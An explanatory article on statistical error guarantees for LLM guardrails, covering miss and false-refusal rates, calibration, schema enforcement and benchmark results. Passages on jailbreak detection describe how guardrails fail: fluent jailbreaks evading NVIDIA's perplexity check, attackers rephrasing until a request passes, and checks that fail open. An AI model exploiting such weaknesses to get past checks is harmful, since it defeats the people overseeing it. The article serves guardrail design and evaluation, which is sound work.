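# Statistical error guarantees for LLM output validation and guardrails

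## How an output check works and which error rates matter

Software built on a large language model (LLM) usually checks the model's output before a customer, a database or a payment system receives it. The check can be trivial, such as confirming that a date is valid, or very hard, such as judging whether medical advice is sound. All but the trivial checks let some bad outputs through and stop some good ones. A statistical error guarantee is a claim that limits one of these mistakes, such as "at most 5% of bad outputs get through". Such claims are easy to misread because several percentages describe the same check, and a check can score very well on one and poorly on another.

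### From generation to decision

For example, an online shop might use an LLM to answer refund requests. When a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, the LLM generates a structured record with an order number, an amount, and a message stating that the shop accepts returns within thirty days.

A program first parses the record and confirms that it has all three fields and that the amount is a number. (Some systems prevent malformed records through constrained decoding, which limits the model at every step to text that fits the format.) Next, a filter looks for banned words, a classifier scores the message for abuse, and a second LLM compares the thirty-day statement with the shop's actual returns policy. Each of these is a *validator*, a program or model that tests one property of an output, such as its format, safety or factual support. A *guardrail* is one or more validators plus the action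 taken when a test fails.

The order of checks varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual production order as a pattern filter that needs little compute, then a model-based classifier such as Llama Guard, then validators for business rules and output format. Guardrails also run elsewhere in the pipeline. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, "input rails" can allow, alter or reject the user's message before the LLM receives it, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. "Output rails" can reject the LLM's answer or, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, remove sensitive data from it.

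A format check returns yes or no, but most content checks return a number, so someone has to choose a threshold for passing. Suppose a check compares the kettle message with the returns policy and gives it a doubt score of 0.12, where 0 means no doubt and 1 means certain contradiction. If the shop has set its threshold at 0.30, the message passes, but it would have failed with a score of 0.45. The rule that compares the score with the threshold is called a *gate*.

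The action taken after a failed check matters as much as the check itself. *Validator OnFail Actions*, from the documentation for the widely known validation library Guardrails AI, illustrates the options with a toy validator that fails any text containing one of two rude words. If the output is "damn you!", the "reask" action sends the LLM a new prompt that includes the error message. "Fix" deletes the word and returns "you!". "Refrain" returns nothing, "noop" logs the failure and returns the text unchanged, and "exception" raises an error for the surrounding program to handle. A combined action fixes the text and then, unlike plain "fix", runs the validator again on the result. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complicated applications because they let the program take a different path depending on which validator failed.

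(Even the toy makes both kinds of mistake. It matches letters exactly, capitals included, so "Damn you!" passes and a sentence about eternal damnation fails.)

Real systems chain these actions. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that call outside tools, the guardrail intercepts each proposed tool call and lets it pass, sends it back with corrective feedback, or blocks it. After two failed retries, the block becomes permanent and a person gets an alert with the full history. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes pausing a run before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until somebody approves or rejects the call. A gate can also have several thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) divides a phishing filter's scores into four tiers. Depending on the tier, the filter clears the email automatically, sends it to an analyst,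 escalates it to a specialist, or blocks it reversibly.

*Abstention* means withholding an output or a verdict, or passing it to a person, because the score is not good enough. The research literature calls this arrangement "selective prediction", which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines as a predictor paired with a selector that decides whether to answer. After an abstention, the customer still needs an answer about the kettle. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) calls whatever takes over the *fallback* (regeneration, doing the work by hand, or a human decision) and points out that a rejection does not make the fallback's result correct.

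### Four error rates

An output is bad if it has the fault the guardrail is meant to stop, and good otherwise. The guardrail can accept or reject either kind, which gives four possible outcomes. Error rates based on these outcomes are easy to confuse because they can have different denominators.

The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that the gate accepts. The *false refusal rate* is the share of good ones that it rejects. The *delivered error rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are bad, which is the figure a customer experiences. The *overall error rate* is the share of all outputs that are both bad and accepted. Alongside them stands the *acceptance rate*, the share of all outputs that the gate lets through. (Many papers call this "coverage", a word with another meaning in conformal prediction.)

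If the shop has 10,000 outputs and 2% are bad, there are 200 bad outputs and 9,800 good ones. A gate that catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones stops 180 bad outputs and accepts the other 20. It also accepts 9,310 good outputs and rejects 490. The right-hand column shows the results for the same gate when 20% of the outputs are bad.

| Rate | What it divides | 2% bad | 20% bad |
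|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | bad and accepted ÷ all bad | 20/200 = 10% | 200/2,000 = 10% |
| False refusal rate | good and rejected ÷ all good | 490/9,800 = 5% | 400/8,000 = 5% |
| Delivered error rate | bad and accepted ÷ all accepted | 20/9,330 = 0.21% | 200/7,800 = 2.6% |
| Overall error rate | bad and accepted ÷ all outputs | 20/10,000 = 0.2% | 200/10,000 = 2% |
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ all outputs | 93.3% | 78% |
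| Correct share of rejections | bad and rejected ÷ all rejected | 180/670 = 27% | 1,800/2,200 = 82% |
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ all outputs | 94.9% | 94% |

The miss rate and the false refusal rate don't change with the base rate (the share of outputs that are bad), because the first is measured only on bad outputs and the second only on good ones. For that reason, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented citations, uses this pair for its main comparison. In this example, the delivered error rate rises about twelvefold and the share of rejections that are correct rises from roughly one in four to four in five, though the gate is the same. A reviewer who checks the rejected outputs when the base rate is 2% finds mostly good work and may well conclude that the gate is broken.

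Suppose a share π of outputs is bad, and let m be the miss rate and f the false refusal rate. The overall error rate is then πm, and the acceptance rate is πm + (1 − π)(1 − f). The delivered error rate is the overall error rate divided by the acceptance rate. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this ratio because a user who relies on accepted answers cares about errors among those answers, not among all outputs.

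A gate that rejects everything has an overall error rate of zero, so a supplier can always meet a guarantee on that rate alone by rejecting every output. Tan therefore asks for both a maximum delivered error rate and a minimum acceptance rate. Without the minimum, a supplier can achieve a low error rate by rejecting outputs.

False refusals also matter because people may have to review them. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A filter that catches 90% of the phishing and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail catches 450 attacks and sends about 500 legitimate emails to the analysts. If the false refusal rate is actually 1.5%, the analysts receive about 750 legitimate emails, or 250 more to read every day. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false refusal rate, so improving both requires a scorer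 that better separates good outputs from bad ones.

The miss rate stays constant only if the kind of bad output stays the same. When bad outputs become more common, the cause is often something new, such as a changed prompt, a new type of customer, or an attacker, and the gate may catch these new bad outputs less often.

Retries can also let more bad answers through, so a miss rate measured on single attempts does not apply to a system that keeps trying until something passes. Suppose the LLM gets 200 of 10,000 requests wrong every time, and the gate has an independent 90% chance of catching each wrong attempt. With one attempt, 20 bad answers get through. With two retries, the chance that at least one wrong attempt gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so 54 bad answers get through. This is close to the worst case, since a retry with a useful error message often turns a bad answer into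 a good one.

### Where the threshold comes from

The shop's threshold of 0.30 may be a guess. To choose it better, the shop needs a *calibration set*, which is a set of labelled examples that were not used to build the scorer. In practice, the shop runs the finished system on perhaps a thousand real requests, has people mark each answer good or bad, and then picks a threshold at which the error rate it has chosen to control is low enough.

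Keeping the examples separate matters because a scorer tends to look better on cases used to develop it. Bista and colleagues insist on a fixed order: train the scorer, validate it, freeze it, calibrate on separate data, and deploy. After any update to the scorer, calibration starts again with fresh examples. Tan adds that the version of the LLM that writes the outputs must also stay fixed. A new model makes new mistakes, and the old threshold was not calibrated on them.

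The labels need the same care, since "bad" must have a definite meaning. Kim and colleagues raise the case of a real paper cited with the wrong conference. Whether that counts as an invented citation or a minor error changes every error rate in the table.

Applying calibration results to future outputs relies on an assumption called *exchangeability*. The calibration cases and a new case are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so nothing about the new case shows that it came last. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The assumption fails if the shop calibrates in March and deploys during the Christmas rush, or if customers learn which phrasings get a refund approved. It can also fail before deployment. Bista and colleagues note that emails are confirmed as legitimate through automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations, and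 each route selects a different kind of email.

Conformal prediction sets thresholds from ranks in the calibration set. Its guarantees depend on the data seen in use coming from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the distributions differ, which is called *distribution shift*, the guarantees can weaken or fail without any visible change in the software.

### What "95%" leaves out

The gate in the worked example makes the right decision on 94.9% of outputs when 2% are bad. Accepting every output without the gate would raise accuracy to 98%, because 9,800 of the 10,000 outputs are good. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that when most cases are safe, correct verdicts on them keep accuracy high even if the guardrail misses many risky cases. They report recall (one minus the miss rate) and precision (the share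 of warnings that are correct) alongside accuracy.

Even a well-chosen rate must refer to a specific population of inputs. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two may differ, and the wider figure is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample of that universe. A shop that wants to estimate accuracy on next month's refund requests needs the wider figure, which applies only if those requests belong to the same universe.

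"95% guaranteed" sounds firmer but is just as incomplete, because it doesn't specify which error rate is at most 5%. If it means that at most 5% of bad outputs get through, the example gate fails, since it misses 10% of them. If it means that the gate rejects at most 5% of good outputs, the gate just meets the guarantee. If it means that at most 5% of delivered outputs are bad, the gate meets it easily, but when only 2% of generated outputs are bad, delivering all of them unchecked would meet it too.

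Some guarantees have two numbers, and "95%" could be one minus either: α, the largest error rate the user will tolerate, or δ, the allowed probability that the calibration set produces a threshold whose error rate exceeds α. Other guarantees combine the two sources of chance, the calibration draw and the new case, into a single probability. The conformal prediction guarantee that *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) starts from is of this kind. It holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular shop, which has only one, may sit above or below that average. None of these guarantees gives the probability that this particular kettle message is right.

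A low error rate on ordinary requests gives little assurance against an attacker who rephrases a request until one version gets through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that no inspection of outputs can exactly enforce a rule such as "never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. They propose that the rule's makers instead state the error rate they will tolerate, and the kinds of use and attacker for which that rate is meant to hold.

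The shop's complete claim, which a buyer could check, therefore covers English refund requests like those of the past quarter, with this version of the model and this scorer. For those requests, at most 1% of accepted replies contradict the returns policy as trained reviewers read it, and the gate accepts at least 80% of replies. The calibration had at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks either limit. The claim does not cover customers who are trying to fool the system.

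### What can back a claim

Some claims hold by construction. If a program releases only records whose amount field is a number, and the program is correct, then every released amount is a number, regardless of who or what wrote it. Establishing this requires no sample or base rate, but the guarantee covers only a narrow property. The amount can be a valid number and still be the wrong refund.

For properties like truth or harmfulness, people usually estimate a gate's error rates by labelling a sample of outputs, running the gate on them and counting its errors. The estimates apply to outputs like those in the sample, and the uncertainty in the miss rate depends on how many bad outputs the sample contained. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 labelled outputs contain only about 20 bad ones, which is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

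A theorem can turn such a sample into a limit on future error if its assumptions hold. The proof can be correct even when exchangeability is plainly false for the shop, so in practice the dispute is about the data. Tan records each supporting condition separately, along with the kind of evidence behind it, which may be a proof, data, a recorded decision by somebody with authority, or an engineering judgement backed by tests and review. A proved calibration method may therefore rest on a population that somebody merely declared. Tan also declines to rank the resulting guarantees on one scale, which seems right because certainty about a refund's format and a 1% error rate for whether it is true meet different needs.

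Finally, the record of a system in use covers the real population, including whatever the calibration set left out, but it makes false refusals much easier to see than false acceptances. Customers complain about refusals, and reviewers check rejected outputs. In the worked example, the 20 bad outputs are among 9,330 accepted ones that nobody had a reason to question, and a reviewer sampling the accepted outputs at random has to read several hundred, on average, to find a bad one.

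## Schema checks and constrained decoding as proof by construction

### What a schema can require

Programs often exchange records in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. JSON Schema is a standard language for describing which records are acceptable. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists the rules its service can enforce on a field's type (such as text, number, list or nested record), a fixed set of allowed values, a pattern for text, a named format such as a date or email address, the range of a number, and the length of a list. A schema also sets which fields are required and can forbid any others.

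An accounts department might use this schema for invoices, all four fields being required:

| Field | Rule in the schema | Value in the record |
|---|---|---|
| invoice_number | text: "INV-" and six digits | INV-004217 |
| invoice_date | text in date format | 2026-03-04 |
| currency | GBP, EUR or USD | GBP |
| total | number, at least 0 | 1240.00 |

The record passes every rule, but the date is wrong. The invoice came from a British supplier and carries the date 03/04/2026, which means 3 April. The model recorded it as 4 March, so the company will pay a month early.

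To test a record after generation, a validator parses the text and then goes through the schema and the record together, comparing each value with its rules and noting where any rule fails. If the validator program is correct, its miss rate and its false refusal rate are both zero for the property "fits this schema". (Programmers can still get less than they expect. Python's jsonschema library ignores format rules, including the one for dates, unless somebody switches format checking on.)

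JSON Schema cannot express some simple rules, such as requiring an invoice's line items to add up to its total, so ordinary code has to check them. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, ran into this problem when they asked a model to spread a total weight of 1 over eleven possible ratings. The model wrote valid JSON, but the weights often failed to add up to exactly 1, and only 86.2% of its answers met the requirements.

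### How constrained decoding works

A check after generation can only reject a bad record, whereas constrained decoding stops the model from writing one. An LLM writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick:

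1. Before generation starts, a compiler turns the schema into an automaton or a grammar, which determines what may follow any partly written record. After "2026-0", for example, a date can continue only with a digit from 1 to 9.
2. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid record and sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
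4. It picks a token, moves the automaton to its next state and repeats. The token that ends the output becomes available only once the record is complete.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two constrained decoding tools. Outlines converts the schema to a regular expression and then to a finite-state machine, while XGrammar compiles a grammar and records the permitted tokens as a row of bits. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and slowed generation by 9–13% on four of the five models.

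Suppose the model has written "2026-" for the invoice date. For the next token, it assigns a probability of 45% to "03", 35% to "04", and 20% to tokens that cannot continue a date, such as "March". Masking removes the 20%, and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.80 gives about 56% for "03" and 44% for "04". The odds between the two months are still 9 to 7, because the schema contains no information about this invoice.

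Masking preserves the odds at each step but can change the odds of whole outputs. Suppose another invoice allows sixty days for payment, but the schema accepts only "net 30" or "due on receipt". The model gives "net" a probability of 70% and "due" 30%. After "net", it gives "60" a probability of 90% and "30" 10%. Without masking, it would write "net 60" 63% of the time, "due on receipt" 30% and "net 30" 7%. If the software discarded the invalid outputs, "net 30" would make up 7/37 of the rest, or 19%. With masking, it makes up 70%, because both first words are permitted and "30" is the only permitted continuation of "net".

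In general, let Zᵢ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i. Masging gives a valid output y the probability p(y) ÷ (Z₁Z₂…Zₙ). Discarding invalid outputs gives it p(y) ÷ V, where V is the probability that an unconstrained output is valid. The two agree only if the product of the Zs is the same for every valid output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues that showed this distortion towards outputs with correct syntax and worse content. In the example, the schema's designer was also partly at fault for leaving out the right answer. Without masking, "net 60" would have failed the check and somebody might have noticed.

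### What the construction proves

If the compiler translates the schema correctly and generation ends normally, the output fits the schema, because every permitted token leaves a record that can still be completed and the model can stop only when the record is complete.

The exceptions come from the two conditions. The first limits which schemas a provider accepts. OpenAI's service can enforce all the rules in the invoice schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* excludes numerical limits, so its service would return an error for the "at least 0" rule. Databricks' *Structured outputs* excludes patterns, which rules out the one for the invoice number. AWS checks each schema against a supported subset of the schema language and immediately returns an error if the schema uses any other feature. Users can see these errors, and the usual remedy is to drop the unsupported rule from the enforced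 schema and check the output against that rule after generation.

Anthropic also limits schema size. It accepts at most 24 optional fields per request because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and it stops compilation after 180 seconds.

Output may also fail to match the schema if it reaches the token limit, which cuts the record off partway, or if the model refuses a request for safety reasons, because a refusal takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both flag these cases in the response, so a program can check for them. Anthropic also documents one exception that it does not flag, in which a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, such as "Topic" for "topic".

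JSON allows any amount of whitespace between the parts of a record, so a model under constrained decoding can also fail by emitting blank lines forever. When Ruiz and colleagues enforced a schema with the serving program vLLM, their model sometimes produced newlines until it hit the token limit, and they dropped the constraint. OpenAI warns that its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, can do the same if the prompt never asks for JSON. The proof guarantees that an unfinished record can be completed, not that the model will complete it. A grammar that permits only a fixed amount of whitespace prevents this failure.

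### Valid records with wrong values

Singh and colleagues scored format and values separately for 21 models. In each task, the model receives a source text, a question and a schema. The sources are 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings. The scans and recordings are already converted to text, so the test measures only extraction. Value accuracy is the share of values in the reference record that the model reproduced exactly, and an output that breaks the schema scores zero.

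The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of cases but got the whole record right in only 48.6%. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35", an error no format check could catch.

The scoring is harsh, though. "USA" earns nothing if the reference is "United States", and a correct list in a different order can lose every point. Under a measure that gives credit for partly matching text, the best model on the meetings scores 46.4% instead of 23.7%. That is still poor, but the 23.7% doesn't mean that three out of four values are false.

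*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) scores each field by its own standard: exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount, and an LLM's judgement for free text. It tested six commercial models from the second half of 2025 on 35 PDFs, using five schemas of 12 to 369 fields. When a model produced a valid record, 72.9% of its fields passed. That figure overstates the models' accuracy because valid records came mostly from the easier documents.

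Larger models do not necessarily get the values right, even when they fill in nearly every field. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 synthetic office emails with small schemas. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, missing fields almost vanished as model size rose from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, but the largest version, with 70 billion, still had at least one wrong value in about half of its records.

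### Whether enforcement lowers accuracy

These results show that enforcing a schema isn't enough, but the studies disagree on whether it also makes values worse. The clearest evidence of harm comes from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested three very small models on the same 1,000 short problems with and without an enforced schema. In a second test, one of the models turned 200 requests into calendar entries. The table compares requesting a schema or format only in the prompt with enforcing a schema.

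| Study | Models and task | Valid format | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, meetings | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash, meetings | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% |
| | GPT-5.4, meetings | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | six commercial models, PDFs | 51% → 37% | best model: 6.9% → 5.5% of fields |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | 22 open models, emails | failed runs: 1,597 → 18 | perfect records: 7,791 → 7,646 |
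| Ray | three models of 0.5–1.7 billion parameters, short problems | 61.5% → 100% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| | one of these models, calendar entries | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Chavan | five models of 0.6–4 billion parameters, 14 tasks | 78.6–100% → 100% | 77.1–100% → 94.3–100% (XGrammar) |

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Ray's fall from 19.7% to 11.0% counts right answers even when they are inside broken JSON that no program could use. If only right answers in usable records count, the fall is from 12.0% to 11.0%, which is within the margin of error. Chavan's scoring, by contrast, favors type enforcement. It gives no credit for a price written as the text "4.98" but full credit for the number 4.98, so enforcing the type turns a failure into a success. This is reasonable for software that needs a number, but the model had read the receipt correctly both times. Chavan's score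 for tool calls also checks only that the required arguments are present, so one model earned full marks for an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Tenckhoff and colleagues counted 14,171 individual mistakes without enforcement and 20,652 with it. A failed run adds no value mistakes to the count, so some of the increase comes from wrong values in the 1,579 runs that enforcement kept from failing. That doesn't explain all of it, because the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also fell from 433 perfect records to 364. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from at most 205 perfect records to 390, presumably because more of its original errors were in the format.

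The résumé schema accounts for most of the fall in validity that Ferguson and colleagues found. Across 210 attempts, valid records dropped from 107 without schema enforcement to 77 with it. The résumé schema had yielded 26 valid records without enforcement, but every provider rejected it when enforcement was on. On the other four schemas, the total fell only from 81 to 77, although the share of correct fields changed greatly for some models. GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers, while GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements. On the 369-field schema for company filings, no model produced a valid record with or without enforcement.

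For the larger models in Singh and colleagues' comparison, enforcement seems to leave the reading of the source almost untouched. Since invalid records score zero, dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records gives a rough accuracy among valid ones. It moves by less than one percentage point for each of the three models. (GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid records with enforcement than without, which the proof may appear to rule out. A cap of 2,048 tokens per answer is one possible cause.)

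The results differ for very small models on tasks that require reasoning. Ray's main schema has only an answer field, so the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. In a smaller trial with four models, 26.8% of answers were correct with this schema, 36.5% with an added rationale field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem in free text before formatting the answer. The trial used 20 examples per task type for each model, so this ranking is only suggestive. Anthropic's service already puts free text before formatting for models that reason before answering, because it applies the grammar only to the final output.

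Broken JSON can't explain the drop in accuracy on the calendar test, because both methods produced only valid records and enforcement still nearly halved accuracy. A request for a 30-minute meeting, for example, became a valid entry for 180 minutes. In 102 of the 104 failures, the duration was the only error, which looks more like a quirk in how one model writes one number under one decoder than a general loss of ability. Another of Ray's models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement because it formatted so badly without it.

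The findings are mostly compatible. Enforcement helps a model whose main fault is formatting, but it can hurt one that already formats well or needs room to reason step by step. A team can find out which case applies by running the same examples with and without enforcement and counting the records that are both usable and correct. That comparison is easy to run for an invoice reader, but comparing averages is not enough to bound the risk from wrong tool-call arguments.

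### Retrying until the record passes

If a service cannot enforce a schema, OpenAI recommends using a validation library and, potentially, retries. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Retrying adds few attempts, since a request limited to three takes 1.11 on average.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Chavan repeated the tests at three temperatures (settings for how randomly the software picks tokens), with three samples at each, and found that the format failures were stable. Suppose half of the 10% comes from requests that fail every time. Then about 5% of requests still fail after three attempts, fifty times the 0.1% expected under independence. In general, if a request fails with probability p on each attempt, the share still failing after three attempts is the average of p³ over all requests, which is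 never less than the cube of the average p. If the software always picks the most probable token, an unchanged prompt will normally produce the same broken record again. A useful retry therefore changes something, such as by adding the error message to the prompt or raising the token limit.

(Plain retries do have one advantage over masking. Keeping the first valid output from independent attempts preserves the model's own odds among valid outputs, so "net 30" would get 19% in the payment example, not 70%. The price is that three attempts would all fail a quarter of the time.)

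As Ray points out, retries triggered by a parser don't correct wrong values in valid records. Suppose 15% of valid records contain a wrong value, whichever attempt produced them. If a single attempt yields a valid record for 90% of requests, then 13.5% of all requests yield a valid record with a wrong value. With three attempts, these figures rise to 99.9% and almost 15%. The error rate among valid records stays at 15%, but the error rate across all requests rises slightly because more requests yield a valid record.

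To reduce wrong values, the loop needs a validator that tests them. For example, code can compare the total with the line items. A schema can permit an empty date so that the model can abstain when the date is doubtful, but the schema cannot determine when the model should abstain. If the model records 3 April as 4 March, nothing in the record shows the error, so a validator has to check the date against the invoice.

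## Benchmarks of content checks and confidence thresholds

A validator that compares the recorded date with the invoice has to interpret text, and no program does that without mistakes. The number of mistakes depends on both the scorer and the threshold.

### What the checks compute

Checks for personal data often begin with pattern rules. A regular expression finds text in a set format, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, and a checksum then removes most chance matches. For card numbers, the program doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits and requires a total divisible by ten. A random number passes this test one time in ten. Nearby words such as "card" or "payment" raise the match's confidence score. Names and places follow no such pattern, so the check also needs an entity recogniser, a trained model that labels words with categories such as person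 or place. Presidio, an open-source library originally developed by Microsoft, combines these methods and returns each match with a confidence score. The guardrail then usually masks the match or blocks the whole text.

Such rules can flag harmless text and miss real disclosures. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", which contains a number that passes the checksum but doesn't disclose a card. No sixteen-digit pattern matches "My credit card number ends in 4327", although it discloses part of a card number.

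The usual check for harmful text is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Its input is the user's request, the LLM's response, or both. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* validator uses a small model to score text separately on seven labels, including threat, insult and obscenity. If any score exceeds the threshold, the validator removes the offending sentence or, in another mode, the whole text. Larger guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are LLMs trained to output "safe" or "unsafe". These classifiers tend to reject harmless text that shares words with harmful text, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and to accept harmful text written in mild language.

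A harm score may measure severity rather than probability. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, the severity score in Amazon's Bedrock service takes one of six values from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the content matches a category, not the model's confidence. A mild insult should therefore score low even if the model identifies it as an insult with complete confidence.

A grounding check tests a claim against a source. The classic tool is an entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that scores each response for support from the source and relevance to the question, and blocks it if either score is too low. If the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for Japan's capital,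 "The capital of Japan is London" should fail on support and "The capital of UK is London" should fail on relevance.

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a different design, in which an LLM searches a set of documents and reports its confidence that the text contains an unsupported claim. This can fail if the search misses the relevant passage. Grounding checks can also penalize reasonable inferences, as the older of AWS's two versions does, because the source does not state them. Even a perfect grounding check will accept a false answer about the kettle if the stored returns policy is out of date.

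### The thresholds that toolkits ship

The documentation of four widely used toolkits rarely gives the error rate for a threshold. The main exception is NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, which covers two checks for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around an LLM's safety training).

| Check | Threshold | Error rates given at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, Guardrails AI | 0.5, default | none |
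| Personal data, NVIDIA | 0.2, default | none |
| Grounding, AWS | 0.7, suggested start | none |
| Grounding, OpenAI | 0.7, suggested start | none |
| Long, fluent jailbreaks, NVIDIA | 89.79, default | misses 68.81%, wrongly flags 7.44% |
| Jailbreaks with a garbled beginning or end, NVIDIA | 1,845.65, default | misses 1 of 50, wrongly flags 0.04% |

Guardrails AI chose a threshold of 0.5 because it "worked best" in the company's experiments. *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a wrapper around OpenAI's moderation service, also gives a default of 0.5 but no benchmark results. NVIDIA's personal-data check runs on Presidio, whose own default, according to Microsoft, is 0. Presidio therefore returns every match when a program calls it directly, while NVIDIA's toolkit drops the weakest ones.

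The AWS and OpenAI grounding checks both use a threshold of 0.7, but raising it makes the AWS check stricter and the OpenAI check more lenient. AWS blocks a response when its support score is below the threshold, while OpenAI's check flags a response when the confidence that it is wrong reaches the threshold. AWS also warns that its two versions can score the same response differently, and tells users who switch to test their thresholds on their own data.

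Both of NVIDIA's jailbreak checks use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model (here GPT-2 Large) predicts a text. The check for long, fluent jailbreaks divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. Its threshold of 89.79 is the average value among the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data. A few very high values pull that average far above the median of 47.32, so the check catches fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. A threshold at the median would catch half, but also wrongly refuse more harmless prompts.

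The other threshold, 1,845.65, is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 machine-generated attacks. A check with that threshold must catch 49 of those 50, so that result doesn't show how well the check detects other attacks. The false refusal rate of 0.04% is better evidence because it comes from harmless prompts that were not used to set the threshold.

A guardrail's error rates also depend on what it does when its check breaks. If NVIDIA's jailbreak detector times out, the guardrail blocks the request. OpenAI's grounding check reports no problem if its checker model returns malformed output.

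### Confidence scores from the generating model

The LLM that wrote an output can also supply a score for it, most simply from its token probabilities. Suppose the model writes the invoice date in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, but products shrink as outputs get longer, so *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the geometric mean, here 0.71. Another score in the paper, the token margin, is based on the average gap between the log-probabilities of the most probable token and the second most probable. Both scores can be low for a correct answer that has several equally natural wordings, and high for a wrong answer that is fluently worded.

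A program can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This adds only a few tokens and works with services that hide token probabilities. Models that judge another model's output often report confidence this way. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

Measuring agreement between repeated samples takes more computing. The program runs the same request several times, for example ten, and counts how many answers match the one it plans to deliver. If seven samples read the invoice date as 4 March and three as 3 April, the answer "4 March" has a *self-consistency* score of 0.7. *Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. On a scale where 1 means all ten agree, the seven-to-three split gives 0.73. Both measures give a perfect score to a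 model that misreads every British date the same way.

### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two separate ways. The first, *ranking quality*, is how well it puts good outputs above bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

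Suppose three right answers score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, and two wrong ones score 0.96 and 0.90. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The five answers have an average confidence of 95%, but only 60% of them are right, so the score is overconfident. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 60%, calibration would be perfect on these five, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

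The expected calibration error is a common summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the result is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0%, or 10%.

When a gate's threshold is set from labelled data, only the ranking of the scores matters. Halving every score would ruin calibration, but the gate would accept the same outputs if its threshold were also halved. Calibration matters when someone sets the threshold at 0.95 expecting this to limit errors to 5%.

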